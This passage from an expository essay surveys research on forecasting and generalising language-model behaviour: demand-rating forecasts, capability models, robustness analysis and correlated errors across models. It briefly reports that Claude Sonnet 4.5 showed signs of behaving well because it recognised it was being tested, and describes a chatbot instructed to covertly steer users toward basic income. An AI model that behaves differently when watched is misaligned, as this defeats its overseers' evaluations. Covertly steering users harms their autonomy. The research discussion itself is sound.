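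Zhou and colleagues made their forecasts with a more flexible method. For each of 15 language models, they trained a separate statistical program on that model's past answers to estimate, from the demands of a new question, the probability that the model would answer it correctly. The inputs included a 19th rating, for how hard the answer is to guess.

They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Perfect forecasts score 1 and useless ones 0.5. Knowing only the model's average accuracy also gives 0.5, since every question then gets the same forecast. They compared the demand ratings with two methods that worked from the text of the questions:

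| New questions come from | Demand ratings | Numerical summary of the words | Language model trained to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The methods performed about equally well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, predictions from the summary of the words became useless, presumably because they relied on which words went with easy questions in the old benchmarks. Predictions from the demand ratings were much better, with probabilities off by only about 4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes questions hard in general.

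The forecasts worked less well for models that reason at length. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to too few very hard questions and too few benchmarks with varied demands. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the scales would need many more hard questions to be useful for predicting their results.

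Kearns does not rate the questions, and infers a model's abilities from the pattern of its scores. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with puzzles about logic, language and everyday knowledge. In what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, each ability depends partly on the size of the language model:

$$c_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \epsilon_{kj}$$

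Here $c_{kj}$ is ability $k$ of model $j$, $n_j$ is its number of parameters, $w_k$ is how strongly the ability grows with size, and $\epsilon_{kj}$ lets models of the same size differ. The score on each subtask is a weighted sum of five such abilities plus an error for that subtask, after a transformation that accounts for guessing and the maximum score of 100%.

To test the method, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing subtask to estimate how those scores depended on the abilities, and forecast the scores of the top 20%. Forecasts based on size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.16 for the structured model. The error was 1.47 for a rival method that also summarises the scores but makes no separate allowance for size or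 measurement error.

Scores on other tasks are clearly more informative than size alone. The evidence that the structured model beats the rival method is much weaker. Its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, a set of puzzles about when certain events could have happened. The structured model did badly on that subtask too, with an error of 5.9, compared with 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice and came from one benchmark, so the "new" task in each test had a lot in common with the old ones.

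Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, attempted the harder task of forecasting a score from a written description of the experiment alone. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model wrote a description of the task, the data, the prompt and the scoring rule, leaving out the name of the dataset and all results. GPT-5 then estimated the score from this description on a scale from 0 to 100.

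GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always predicting the overall average would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students in the field were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from always predicting the average.

GPT-5 could have memorised some of the results from its training data. To control for this, Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. The average error was 15.0 points, about the same as before, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of its success.

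A 15-point error is too large for most practical decisions, since a model that scores 85% may be useful where one that scores 70% is not. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder for the same model, especially when the real difference was large. Such judgments could help a researcher decide which benchmark to build first.

Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 worst forecasts of accuracy. In 32, GPT-5 had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. In another 22, it had assumed that a model's general ability would carry over equally well to every task. Human readers of the literature face the same two problems, since separate results may not combine and a result from one task may not hold for another.

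### From average scores to unusual behaviour

All three methods forecast how often a model answers correctly or scores well on a benchmark. People who worry about a model's safety usually want to forecast other behaviour, such as deceiving a user or ignoring an instruction in an untested situation.

Safety benchmarks are only slightly harder to forecast than others. In the data of Park and colleagues, GPT-5's average error was 15.8 points for the 63 safety results, compared with 12.0 to 15.5 for the other six kinds of benchmark. But safety results are average scores too, and an average is a poor guide to rare events. If a model does something dangerous in 0.1% of conversations, an error of 15 points is 150 times the true rate, so a forecaster could do very well on benchmarks and still be unable to tell whether that rate is 0.1% or zero.

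Tendencies may also be harder to forecast than abilities. The demand scales work because models are nearly always less likely to succeed on harder questions, so a few ratings put most questions in roughly the right order. There may be no comparable scale for whether a model guesses when it does not know an answer, a tendency that general ability does not explain. Zhou and colleagues leave tendencies and values out of their scales and invite others to add them. It is not yet known whether such scales would forecast behaviour as well as the present ones forecast correct answers.

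Even well-informed researchers can misjudge a single behaviour in a new setting. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to bring up basic income, which they chose because it relates to many everyday subjects. They picked models that were good at finding chances to mention it, and replayed real conversations from their own users to see how often it would come up. They expected nearly every user in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. Adding an economics story to each user's daily news and suggesting economic topics on the home page raised the share to 60%. The chatbot followed its instructions when it could, but the accuracy of the forecast also depended on what users chose to talk about.

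### Whether a good forecast amounts to understanding

If two methods forecast equally well but explain the results differently, we cannot tell from their success which explanation is right. The two methods Kearns compared are an example, since the difference in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. In the rival method, a single component that mostly tracks model size accounts for at least 73% of the variation in scores. In the structured model, no ability dominates in this way, and the largest three together account for 84% of the variation in one typical test.

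A similar doubt applies to the demand scales. Zhou and colleagues report that forecasts based on just six of their 19 ratings are almost as accurate as forecasts based on all 19. The other 13 may still describe real differences between questions, but the accuracy of the forecasts is little evidence that they do.

Someone who understands why a model fails should be able to say what would make it succeed. Zhou and colleagues claim to give causal explanations, such as that a model failed because one of its abilities was too low for the question. But their evidence comes from existing questions, which differ from one another in many ways. A direct test would be to rewrite a question so that it requires less of that ability but is otherwise unchanged, and check whether the model then gets it right.

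Park and colleagues came close to such a test. They took 50 descriptions of experiments and changed only the number of possible answers, from 2 up to 20. In all 50 cases, GPT-5 lowered its forecast as the number rose, by 15.6 points on average. This is sensible, since a guess is less likely to be right with 20 options than with 2. But they did not check whether the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o fall by that much, and they describe the forecasts as based on correlations. Kearns likewise says the structured model does not support causal conclusions.

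A company choosing between two models for a familiar kind of task needs a reliable forecast but doesn't need to know why it works. The reasons become important when the new case differs from all the old ones, because a correlation may then stop holding without warning.

The researchers' own forecast for the persuasion experiment failed, but an explanation of the result can still yield predictions for new settings. If covert persuasion had little effect mainly because basic income seldom came up, it should have a larger effect in a product where people discuss the subject all the time, such as a chatbot for advice on welfare payments. The side experiment on social media fits this explanation, since users who were paid to discuss the subject shifted five times as far as those in the covert group. The explanation could still be wrong, but a researcher can test it in a setting unlike any of the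 earlier ones. Averaging the 0.034 and the 0.36 gives about 0.2, which is wrong for both original settings and doesn't help predict the effect in a third.

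## Explanations that connect findings

The explanation of the persuasion experiment identifies something the effect depends on, so researchers can test it in new settings. Some researchers think findings can be combined only through this kind of explanation, a theory of why each finding holds and therefore where it will stop holding.

Even a very simple theory can connect results that seem to conflict. Suppose a model solves a share $p$ of arithmetic problems without the checking instruction. When it checks its work, it corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of its right ones. If there are no scoring errors, the effect of the instruction is

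$$\Delta = c(1-p) - dp$$

With $p = 0.70$, $c = 0.29$ and $d = 0.01$, the gain is 8 points. For a model that already solves 95% of the problems, the same $c$ and $d$ give a gain of half a point, and above about 97% the instruction lowers accuracy. A meta-analysis of three such models would report heterogeneity, even though the same process produces all three results. The formula works for a new model only if $c$ and $d$ are the same for that model, which the formula does not guarantee.

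### Newell's three proposals

Newell, who doubted that psychologists' findings would ever combine into reliable knowledge, proposed three ways to connect them. One was to build complete models of how people process a task. Psychologists often drew flow diagrams of mental stages, but these didn't specify what determines each next step, as a program must in order to perform the task. Without that, Newell argued, someone can always suggest another way the participants might have done the task, so disputes about how they did it never end.

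Another proposal was to analyse a single complex task completely. Newell's example was Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau wrote a program with several unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number in memory. He measured each quantity in a separate small experiment, rather than adjusting them all until the program's times matched people's. This forced the small experiments to fit together. Newell suggested chess as a larger target, but thought the choice of task hardly mattered.

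The last proposal was to write one program that could read and follow the instructions for many different experiments, or take a standard intelligence test. Newell spent much of his later career on this idea, with a program called Soar.

A language model closely fits the description of the last proposal but does not serve its purpose. A psychologist who writes a program that multiplies the way people do has to work out every step, so the program is also an explanation. Developers produce a language model by training it, which they can do without knowing why it behaves as it does. Complete processing models have the same problem. The parameters of an open model fully specify how it processes any prompt, but usually the only way to predict its output from them is to run the model.

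Dansereau's approach is easier to apply. A researcher could measure $c$ and $d$ separately by asking a model to check 1,000 wrong solutions and 1,000 right ones. The formula would then predict the gain from the checking instruction without having been fitted to that gain. If it predicted 8 points and the real gain was 3, the theory would be missing something, perhaps that the model is less critical of its own solutions than of ones it is given.

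### A checklist of laboratory findings

In 2023, researchers debated in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* whether a model of human vision has to explain laboratory findings. The models were deep neural networks, as language models are, but trained to classify photographs. Many researchers had called them the best available models of how people recognise objects.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) rejected this claim. Much of the networks' reputation came from predicting people's mistakes and brain activity across large collections of images. Such tests average over everything that differs between the images, so a network could predict well by using texture where people use shape. Bowers and colleagues wanted to judge models by controlled experiments, such as comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects.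 They argued that, by that standard, the networks explained almost nothing that psychologists had discovered about vision.

Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, objected that a checklist of laboratory findings was what Newell had warned against. They argued that a model of object recognition first has to recognise objects, and compared worrying about finer results before then to worrying about the tint of a car's windows when the car has no engine. They also expected some laboratory findings to prove irrelevant to vision, and thought nobody could tell which without a model that can do the task.

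In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues denied wanting to abandon neural networks. They had listed improving the networks as the first of four approaches worth pursuing. But they also defended models that cannot process photographs. One of these, JIM, recognises only simple line drawings, yet it accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged, which the networks did not. They added that researchers learn how to improve a network from controlled experiments. For example, the discovery that networks relied too much on texture had led to specific ideas for making them use shape.

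Newell's paper gives each side some support. His call for programs that carry out a whole task favours Love and Mok. But he also told psychologists never to average over different methods of doing a task, which is close to what Bowers and colleagues say about benchmarks. He hoped the number of laboratory findings would double in ten years, and worried only about how they would fit together.

For research on language models, the complaint about averages matters more. Love and Mok's first requirement is easy to meet, because the model being studied can already do the task. Researchers lack an explanation of how it does the task, and a theory can predict average scores well while being wrong about that.

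A post from January 2026, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, discusses the argument by Bowers and colleagues that many demonstrations of similarity between neural networks and people could not have shown the claimed similarity to be false. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. A single gain of 8 points does not severely test the formula for the checking instruction, because many values of $c$ and $d$ would fit that gain. A better test would be to measure $c$ and $d$ separately, use them to predict that the instruction will lower the score of a model that solves 98% of the problems, and then check whether it does.

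### Explaining behaviour from training

Some explanations start from how a model was trained. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why the finished model gave a particular answer. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces, so it could connect findings from models that nobody has compared directly.

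*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides some of the broadest evidence that such an account is possible. The researchers examined more than 1,400 checkpoints saved during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models used either the transformer, which is the usual architecture for language models, or one of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Each model was trained on one of two large collections of text. At every checkpoint, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each of many thousands of words in ordinary English sentences.

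They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple heuristics:

- **Frequency:** how common the word is in general.
- **N-gram probability:** how often the word follows the words just before it. The main analysis used sequences of five words, so it took account of the four preceding words.
- **Semantic similarity:** how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, according to a standard method that represents meanings as lists of numbers.

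The prediction is a weighted sum:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P_1(w) + \beta_2 \log P_5(w) + \beta_3\, \text{sim}(w)$$

Here $P_1$ is the word's frequency, $P_5$ is its five-word probability, and $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to the context. In every model, the weight on frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on five-word probability rose, and finally the weights levelled off. Architecture made little difference. When small models of all three architectures learned from the same text in the same order, their word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from the 80th training step onwards.

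At their peak, the heuristics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models relied mostly on word frequency. The share explained then fell, although it stayed above 50% even for the largest models. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which were already beating the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The heuristics may therefore miss most of what makes a model useful.

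These heuristics also fail to predict most of the effect of changing a prompt. In the false belief task, David either sees Marta move the wine to the fridge or does not. Both versions can end with the words "David thinks the wine is in the". The general frequency of the word "garage" is the same in both versions, as are the four words before it. Its similarity to the context barely changes, because the stories share most of their words. The heuristics therefore predict almost no difference between the versions, although 14 of 41 models showed one. They also predict almost no effect from an instruction placed several sentences before the answer. A theory can therefore explain half the variance in word probabilities but almost none of an effect $\Delta_a(s)$.

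The models in the study are even less like the assistants people use. The study covered only pretraining, the stage before developers train a model to follow instructions, and its Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters. Some tendencies do survive in assistants. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that biases from pretraining persist through later training, and Michaelov and colleagues cite studies in which larger models still favoured common word sequences even when these were wrong. A result about pretraining can therefore suggest which tendencies to look for in an assistant, but not how strong they will be.

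Training studies may also help to explain when findings carry over between models. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes research on models that differ only in their starting parameters. During training, their predictions first become more alike, then less alike, and in the larger models slowly more alike again. Trott speculates that simple word statistics cause the early agreement, and that the larger models later converge on a similar general account of language. If so, a finding should carry over more easily between two large models than between two small ones. However, the largest models compared had only 410 million parameters.

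### From a known mechanism to a new model

Other explanations start from the mechanism inside a trained model. Suppose a model can continue a repeated pattern in its prompt, but loses this ability when researchers disable its induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current word fragment. To conclude that a new model will have the same ability, the researchers need to know that it has induction heads too, that these do the same job, and that nothing else in the model interferes with them.

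If all these conditions hold, the prediction is justified even though nobody has tested the new model's behaviour, but each of them can fail. Biderman and colleagues report that as models store a task in their parameters, they rely less on induction heads to carry it out. Finding the heads in a new model therefore does not show how much they contribute to its answers.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying problem the extrapolator's circle. An experiment on rats supports a conclusion about people only if rats and people are alike in the relevant ways, but a researcher who knew enough about people to establish that might not need the experiment. The checking instruction has the same problem. To find out whether $c$ and $d$ are the same in a new model, a researcher would have to ask the model to check some answers, and could just as easily measure the instruction's effect directly.

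Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ. If earlier work had shown that $c$ and $d$ barely vary among one developer's models, the researcher would need to measure only $p$ in the next one, which can be done without using the instruction. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the finding that $c$ and $d$ barely vary also has a limited scope.

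Trott describes a study, conducted with Pamela Rivière, of how models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a small model, some attention heads began to attend to the informative word at about the time the model began to tell the meanings apart. Disabling such heads made models worse at the task, which is good evidence that the heads contribute to it. But it did not remove the ability completely, particularly in larger models, where several heads did overlapping work. So a mechanism that matters a great deal in a small model may be only one of several in a large one.

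Extrapolating from a mechanism is most useful when checking for the mechanism is much easier than testing for the behaviour. A dangerous response might appear once in a million conversations, while checking the model's internals for the mechanism might take only a few prompts. Researchers would still need strong evidence that the mechanism causes the response, and access to the model's parameters, which most companies keep private.

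### Whether behaviour has to come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that many researchers who look inside models start at the wrong level. They mainly criticise attempts to discover whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions by searching for internal states that play the same roles.

To study whether a model has beliefs, researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. A successful probe suggests that the model represents truth, but such results can be fragile. One probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede's main objection is that even a successful probe leaves other explanations open. For example, the model might accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as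 people sometimes do. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence, so to tell them apart researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does.

They therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many contexts, varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools available to the model and its training. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. In one of their examples, researchers had models read about or debate an issue. Without looking inside the models, they found that this changed both the models' stated views and related choices, such as whether to pick single-use or reusable utensils.

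A possible reply starts from a remark by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, which Friedman and Duede quote. Goldstein and Levinstein write that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". This is not convincing by itself, because researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers do. Behavioural tests are also limited, though, because they cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every context tested. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and they welcome the slow, cautious progress that follows. But testing more contexts only adds more findings. Researchers look for mechanisms because a mechanism might justify a prediction about an untested context.

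Some problems are also hard to detect from a model's behaviour alone, such as when it behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by intervening on the model's internal activity.

Even so, the evidence was that the model's behaviour changed. Friedman and Duede are right that claims about internal states need this kind of check, and they accept that work on mechanisms can produce important results. The reply is strongest against their further claim that such work is not the largest part of understanding models. That may well be true for describing what models do, but behavioural tests alone don't answer the sceptical argument about predicting what models will do in untested contexts.

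### Where a theory already exists

The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that no accepted theory identifies which features of a setting matter. Biderman and colleagues agree that the field is "far from having a scientific theory of AI", but their review suggests that the premise is truer of some behaviours than others.

It is weakest for loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Researchers can forecast the loss at the end of pretraining fairly accurately from the model's size and the amount of computation, and companies use these forecasts to plan training. The forecasts identify features that matter, but they come from curves fitted to earlier models, so they do not explain why loss falls as it does. The order in which models learn word frequencies and longer sequences is also predictable, at least for the kinds of model that Michaelov and colleagues tested.

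Researchers partly understand how language models memorise text. They predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text from late in training. The first experiments did not find this effect, but later ones with better methods did. Other studies found that models usually have to be trained on a passage repeatedly before they can reproduce it word for word. Nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise.

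Social bias is harder to predict. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their real share of it. Matching that share in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that is.

For most findings about finished assistants, such as how often they guess or how well they persuade, the premise still holds. Step-by-step prompting is a partial exception. Much of its effect depends on whether the task involves calculation or symbols, and on whether the model would write out its reasoning without being asked. In the data of Ariel and colleagues, the second factor was enough to estimate Qwen4-Max's gain to within a point. The premise can therefore fail for one behaviour at a time, even without a general theory of language models. No similarly short list of features is known to predict when a model will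 deceive its user.

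## Robustness checks across settings

Researchers without a theory of which features of a setting matter can still vary many of them and see whether a finding holds. If an instruction to check answers helps ten models, with five wordings and on three kinds of problem, most people will trust the finding more than if the instruction had helped once. The main objection is that the ten models, or the five wordings, may all share whatever produced the result.

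### The case for agreement and the case against

The debate began with theoretical models, which are simplified sets of equations, not language models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that no such model of living populations can be general, realistic and precise at once. Every usable model contains false assumptions, and any result might come from one of them. Levins therefore recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If they lead to similar results, those results probably do not depend on the details of any one model.

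One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. A model with two distinct environments and a model with a continuous range of environments both support this. Neither includes genetics, so Levins added a third model with a gene that comes in two versions, and it led to the same conclusion.

A second example shows how agreement can mislead. Two models imply that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. But in both, a species that multiplies faster also declines faster when it is overcrowded, and Levins traced the result to this shared feature. The simpler model is

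$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K}$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ is how fast it can grow and $K$ is the number the environment can support. If predators also remove a share $p$ of the population, the term $-px$ joins the right-hand side, and the population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$. This number rises with $r$, so the result reverses.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how scientists use several different means to "triangulate" on the same object or result. Suppose a test would wrongly support a false claim 20% of the time. If three such tests fail for unrelated reasons, all three will support the claim only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of the time, but if they share the same flaw, the figure is still 20%.

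In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement between theoretical models is seldom evidence for the shared result. If every model in a set implies a result and at least one of the models is true, the result must be true. But researchers rarely know that one is true, and Levins called the models lies. False models may agree because they share a false assumption, and deriving a result in a new way adds no observations.

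Philosophers still disagree about how much of this objection stands. Lehtinen, in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, accepts the objection where only direct evidence for the result counts, but points out that real models have many other results. Evidence for those other results can support the models' shared assumptions, and so indirectly support the robust result. Weisberg answered the objection in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) with a new account of the method. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, Weisberg thinks that robustness may help confirm a result in combination with other evidence, but does not think that it confirms a result by itself.

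Every test of a language model produces new data, so the complaint about missing observations does not apply. The tests still need to be independent and to cover the relevant possibilities.

### How many independent models there are

Suppose a researcher averages the results of $n$ models. Each result has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

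$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent models would give the same variance if there were only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

of them. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as $10/5.5 \approx 1.8$ independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case. If an effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, ten independent models would give a standard error of 1.6 points, but these ten give 3.7.

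*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models classified the logical relation between two sentences, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If the errors had been correlated only because some items were harder than others, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model (71.8%). All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of these.

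A third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But the correlation was nearly as high, at 0.33, on a different task where the majority vote was right 88.7% of the time.

Stronger models may be even less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones made more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

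Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2 on this measure, while the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

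Answers to unrelated requests are an easy comparison, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in the original study, looking at pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but not all of it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests.

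Nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the models' metaphors about time, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They collected answers from people online but decided not to use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A similarity of 0.8 also can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula, because it measures how alike two texts are, not whether two models err on the same questions.

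Dependence between models is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. Finding 43 chatbots that compare time to a river is direct evidence that today's chatbots tend to do so, and their shared training is a reason to expect the same of the next one. They are much weaker evidence about every system that could learn from text. Dependence does most harm when researchers use models to judge other models. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, five leading models graded explanations of how risky different kinds of business are for payment companies. Their scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 human experts on a ten-point scale, a gap that comparing the five models only with each other could not have revealed.

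### Running every reasonable analysis

Researchers also make many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as how to word a prompt or which answers to exclude. In a multiverse analysis, they list these choices, decide which options are defensible, run every combination and report all the results. In a specification-curve analysis, they also sort the results from smallest to largest, show which choices produced each one, and test whether chance could explain the whole set. One way to test this is to randomly shuffle the labels that show which answers came from prompts with the checking instruction, rerun every analysis, and repeat the process many times. The test is needed because the analyses reuse the same data, so 500 positive results out of 500 may provide little more evidence than one.

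Baihan Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, applied this approach to language models that rate depression from interview transcripts. The study combined 11 open models, five wordings of the task, two versions of the transcript and eight ways of obtaining a score. This gave $11 \times 5 \times 2 \times 8 = 880$ possible raters, all of which rated the same 189 people.

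The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in the main symptom scores, and stable differences between the people explained only 10.5%. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points. Conclusions about groups were also unstable. Women scored slightly higher than men on their own questionnaires, but 16% of the 880 raters reversed the direction of the difference, and a published study could have used any one of the 880 alone.

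The study also offers some evidence that robust results are more often right. Raters whose scores changed less when Baihan Lin reworded the task were better at identifying the people whose own questionnaires indicated depression (a correlation of 0.71). Instability was therefore a useful warning sign in this case, but choosing the most stable version of each model gave no better results than using a plain version fixed in advance. The models were fairly small and could not reason before answering, so leading models may depend less on these choices.

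### Ten features in 128 settings

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 settings, but with a fractional factorial design, researchers can estimate each feature's separate effect and all pairwise interactions from 128 of them.

To construct the design, write $x_i = +1$ if feature $i$ is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The first seven features take all $2^7 = 128$ combinations, and three rules determine the others:

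$$x_8 = x_1x_2x_3x_7, \qquad x_9 = x_2x_3x_4x_5, \qquad x_{10} = x_1x_3x_4x_6$$

Every feature is then present in 64 settings and absent in 64. To estimate its effect, a researcher subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it. Any two features occur together in 32 settings, separately in 32 each and not at all in 32. The average interaction between features $a$ and $b$ is therefore

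$$\bar{y}_{ab} - \bar{y}_a - \bar{y}_b + \bar{y}_0$$

where each term is an average over 32 settings. Every estimate draws on all 128 settings, so the design wastes very little data.

Testing only some of the possible settings makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Multiplying the first rule by $x_3x_7$ gives $x_3x_7x_8 = x_1x_2$ in every setting tested. If features 3, 7 and 8 have a joint effect beyond their pairwise interactions, it will look exactly like an interaction between features 1 and 2. The design therefore works only if interactions among three or more features are negligible. Sengupta's test of 16 of the 32 combinations of training improvements had the same limitation.

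Nobody has shown that such interactions are negligible for prompts in general. A researcher can check for them by choosing some of the other 896 settings at random, forecasting their scores from the estimated effects, and then testing those settings. If the forecasts fail, the researcher knows that the simple account is wrong.

### Mapping the possible experiments

A factorial design needs a short list of features, each with a few fixed values. Almaatouq and colleagues, who repeated Newell's complaint fifty years later, propose integrative experiment design for spaces with more features or values.

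Researchers first list all the ways experiments on a question could differ, drawing on every relevant theory. If the question is whether groups outperform individuals, the list might include the kind of task, the size of the group, its members' skills and how they communicate. These differences are the dimensions of a space in which every past or future experiment is a point, so researchers can say how far apart any two experiments are.

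Researchers next choose points to test, perhaps starting with a random sample and later concentrating on regions where theories disagree or predictions are uncertain. Each theory then has to predict results at points that nobody has used to develop it. A theory that predicts well in one region and badly in another has a limited scope, and one that fails unpredictably may be missing a feature. Researchers then revise the theories and repeat the process with new points.

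Studies of risky choices come close to this design. In one study that Almaatouq and colleagues discuss, researchers collected people's decisions on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and compared theories by how well they predicted decisions on new pairs. The method should suit language models even better, because testing another setting may take only minutes and require no participants.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published critical commentaries alongside the proposal. Kellen, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Against naïve induction from experimental data*, defended testing theories piece by piece and saw the proposal as another attempt to automate scientific thinking. Hoffman, Quillien and Burum welcomed the design but thought the lack of good theories was an equally important problem. Primbs, Dudda and colleagues expected researchers to achieve more by meeting to agree on which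 factors matter and how to measure them.

In their reply, Almaatouq and colleagues separated critics who disputed the problem from those who doubted the solution. They wrote that the commentaries had increased their confidence in the method and raised important considerations about how to use it.

The objection about theories is the most serious for language models. A large sample of settings can show that a theory predicts badly, but someone still has to think of a better one. Otherwise, researchers may end up with a statistical program that forecasts scores well but explains little. The proposal for meetings is easier to reconcile with the design, since researchers could use the meetings to choose the features. However, a group that agrees too early may leave out the feature that matters.

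### One evaluation on several measures

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, tested how much the answers of 11 models change when someone words or formats the same request differently. They took 16 prompts from each of six datasets of questions and instructions, then varied the prompts' politeness and length, added irregular spaces, punctuation and capital letters, and turned questions into commands. The rudest version included the sentence "You're a joke", and the politest included an apology for bothering the model.

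They compared each answer with the answer to the original prompt in several ways. One measure counted shared words and phrases, and another estimated whether the meaning had changed. Others covered the model's confidence, its internal activity (for open models) and whether the answer copied the prompt's style, for example by becoming longer when the prompt did. For each measure, the instability of prompt $i$ is

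$$s(i) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \tilde{\Delta}(i,v)^2}$$

where $V$ is the set of variations and $\tilde{\Delta}(i,v)$ is the change that variation $v$ produces, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Squaring the changes prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out, as they did in the average effects of politeness that Meincke and colleagues measured. A score of 0 means that nothing changed.

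Which of two models looked more stable could depend on the measure or the dataset:

| Measure | Data | Scores (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | All six datasets | GPT-5.4: 0.414; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.312 |
| Meaning | All six datasets | GPT-5.4: 0.056; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.105 |
| Internal activity | Natural Questions | Llama 3B: 0.108; Llama 8B: 0.314 |
| Internal activity | HotpotQA | Llama 3B: 0.103; Llama 8B: 0.084 |

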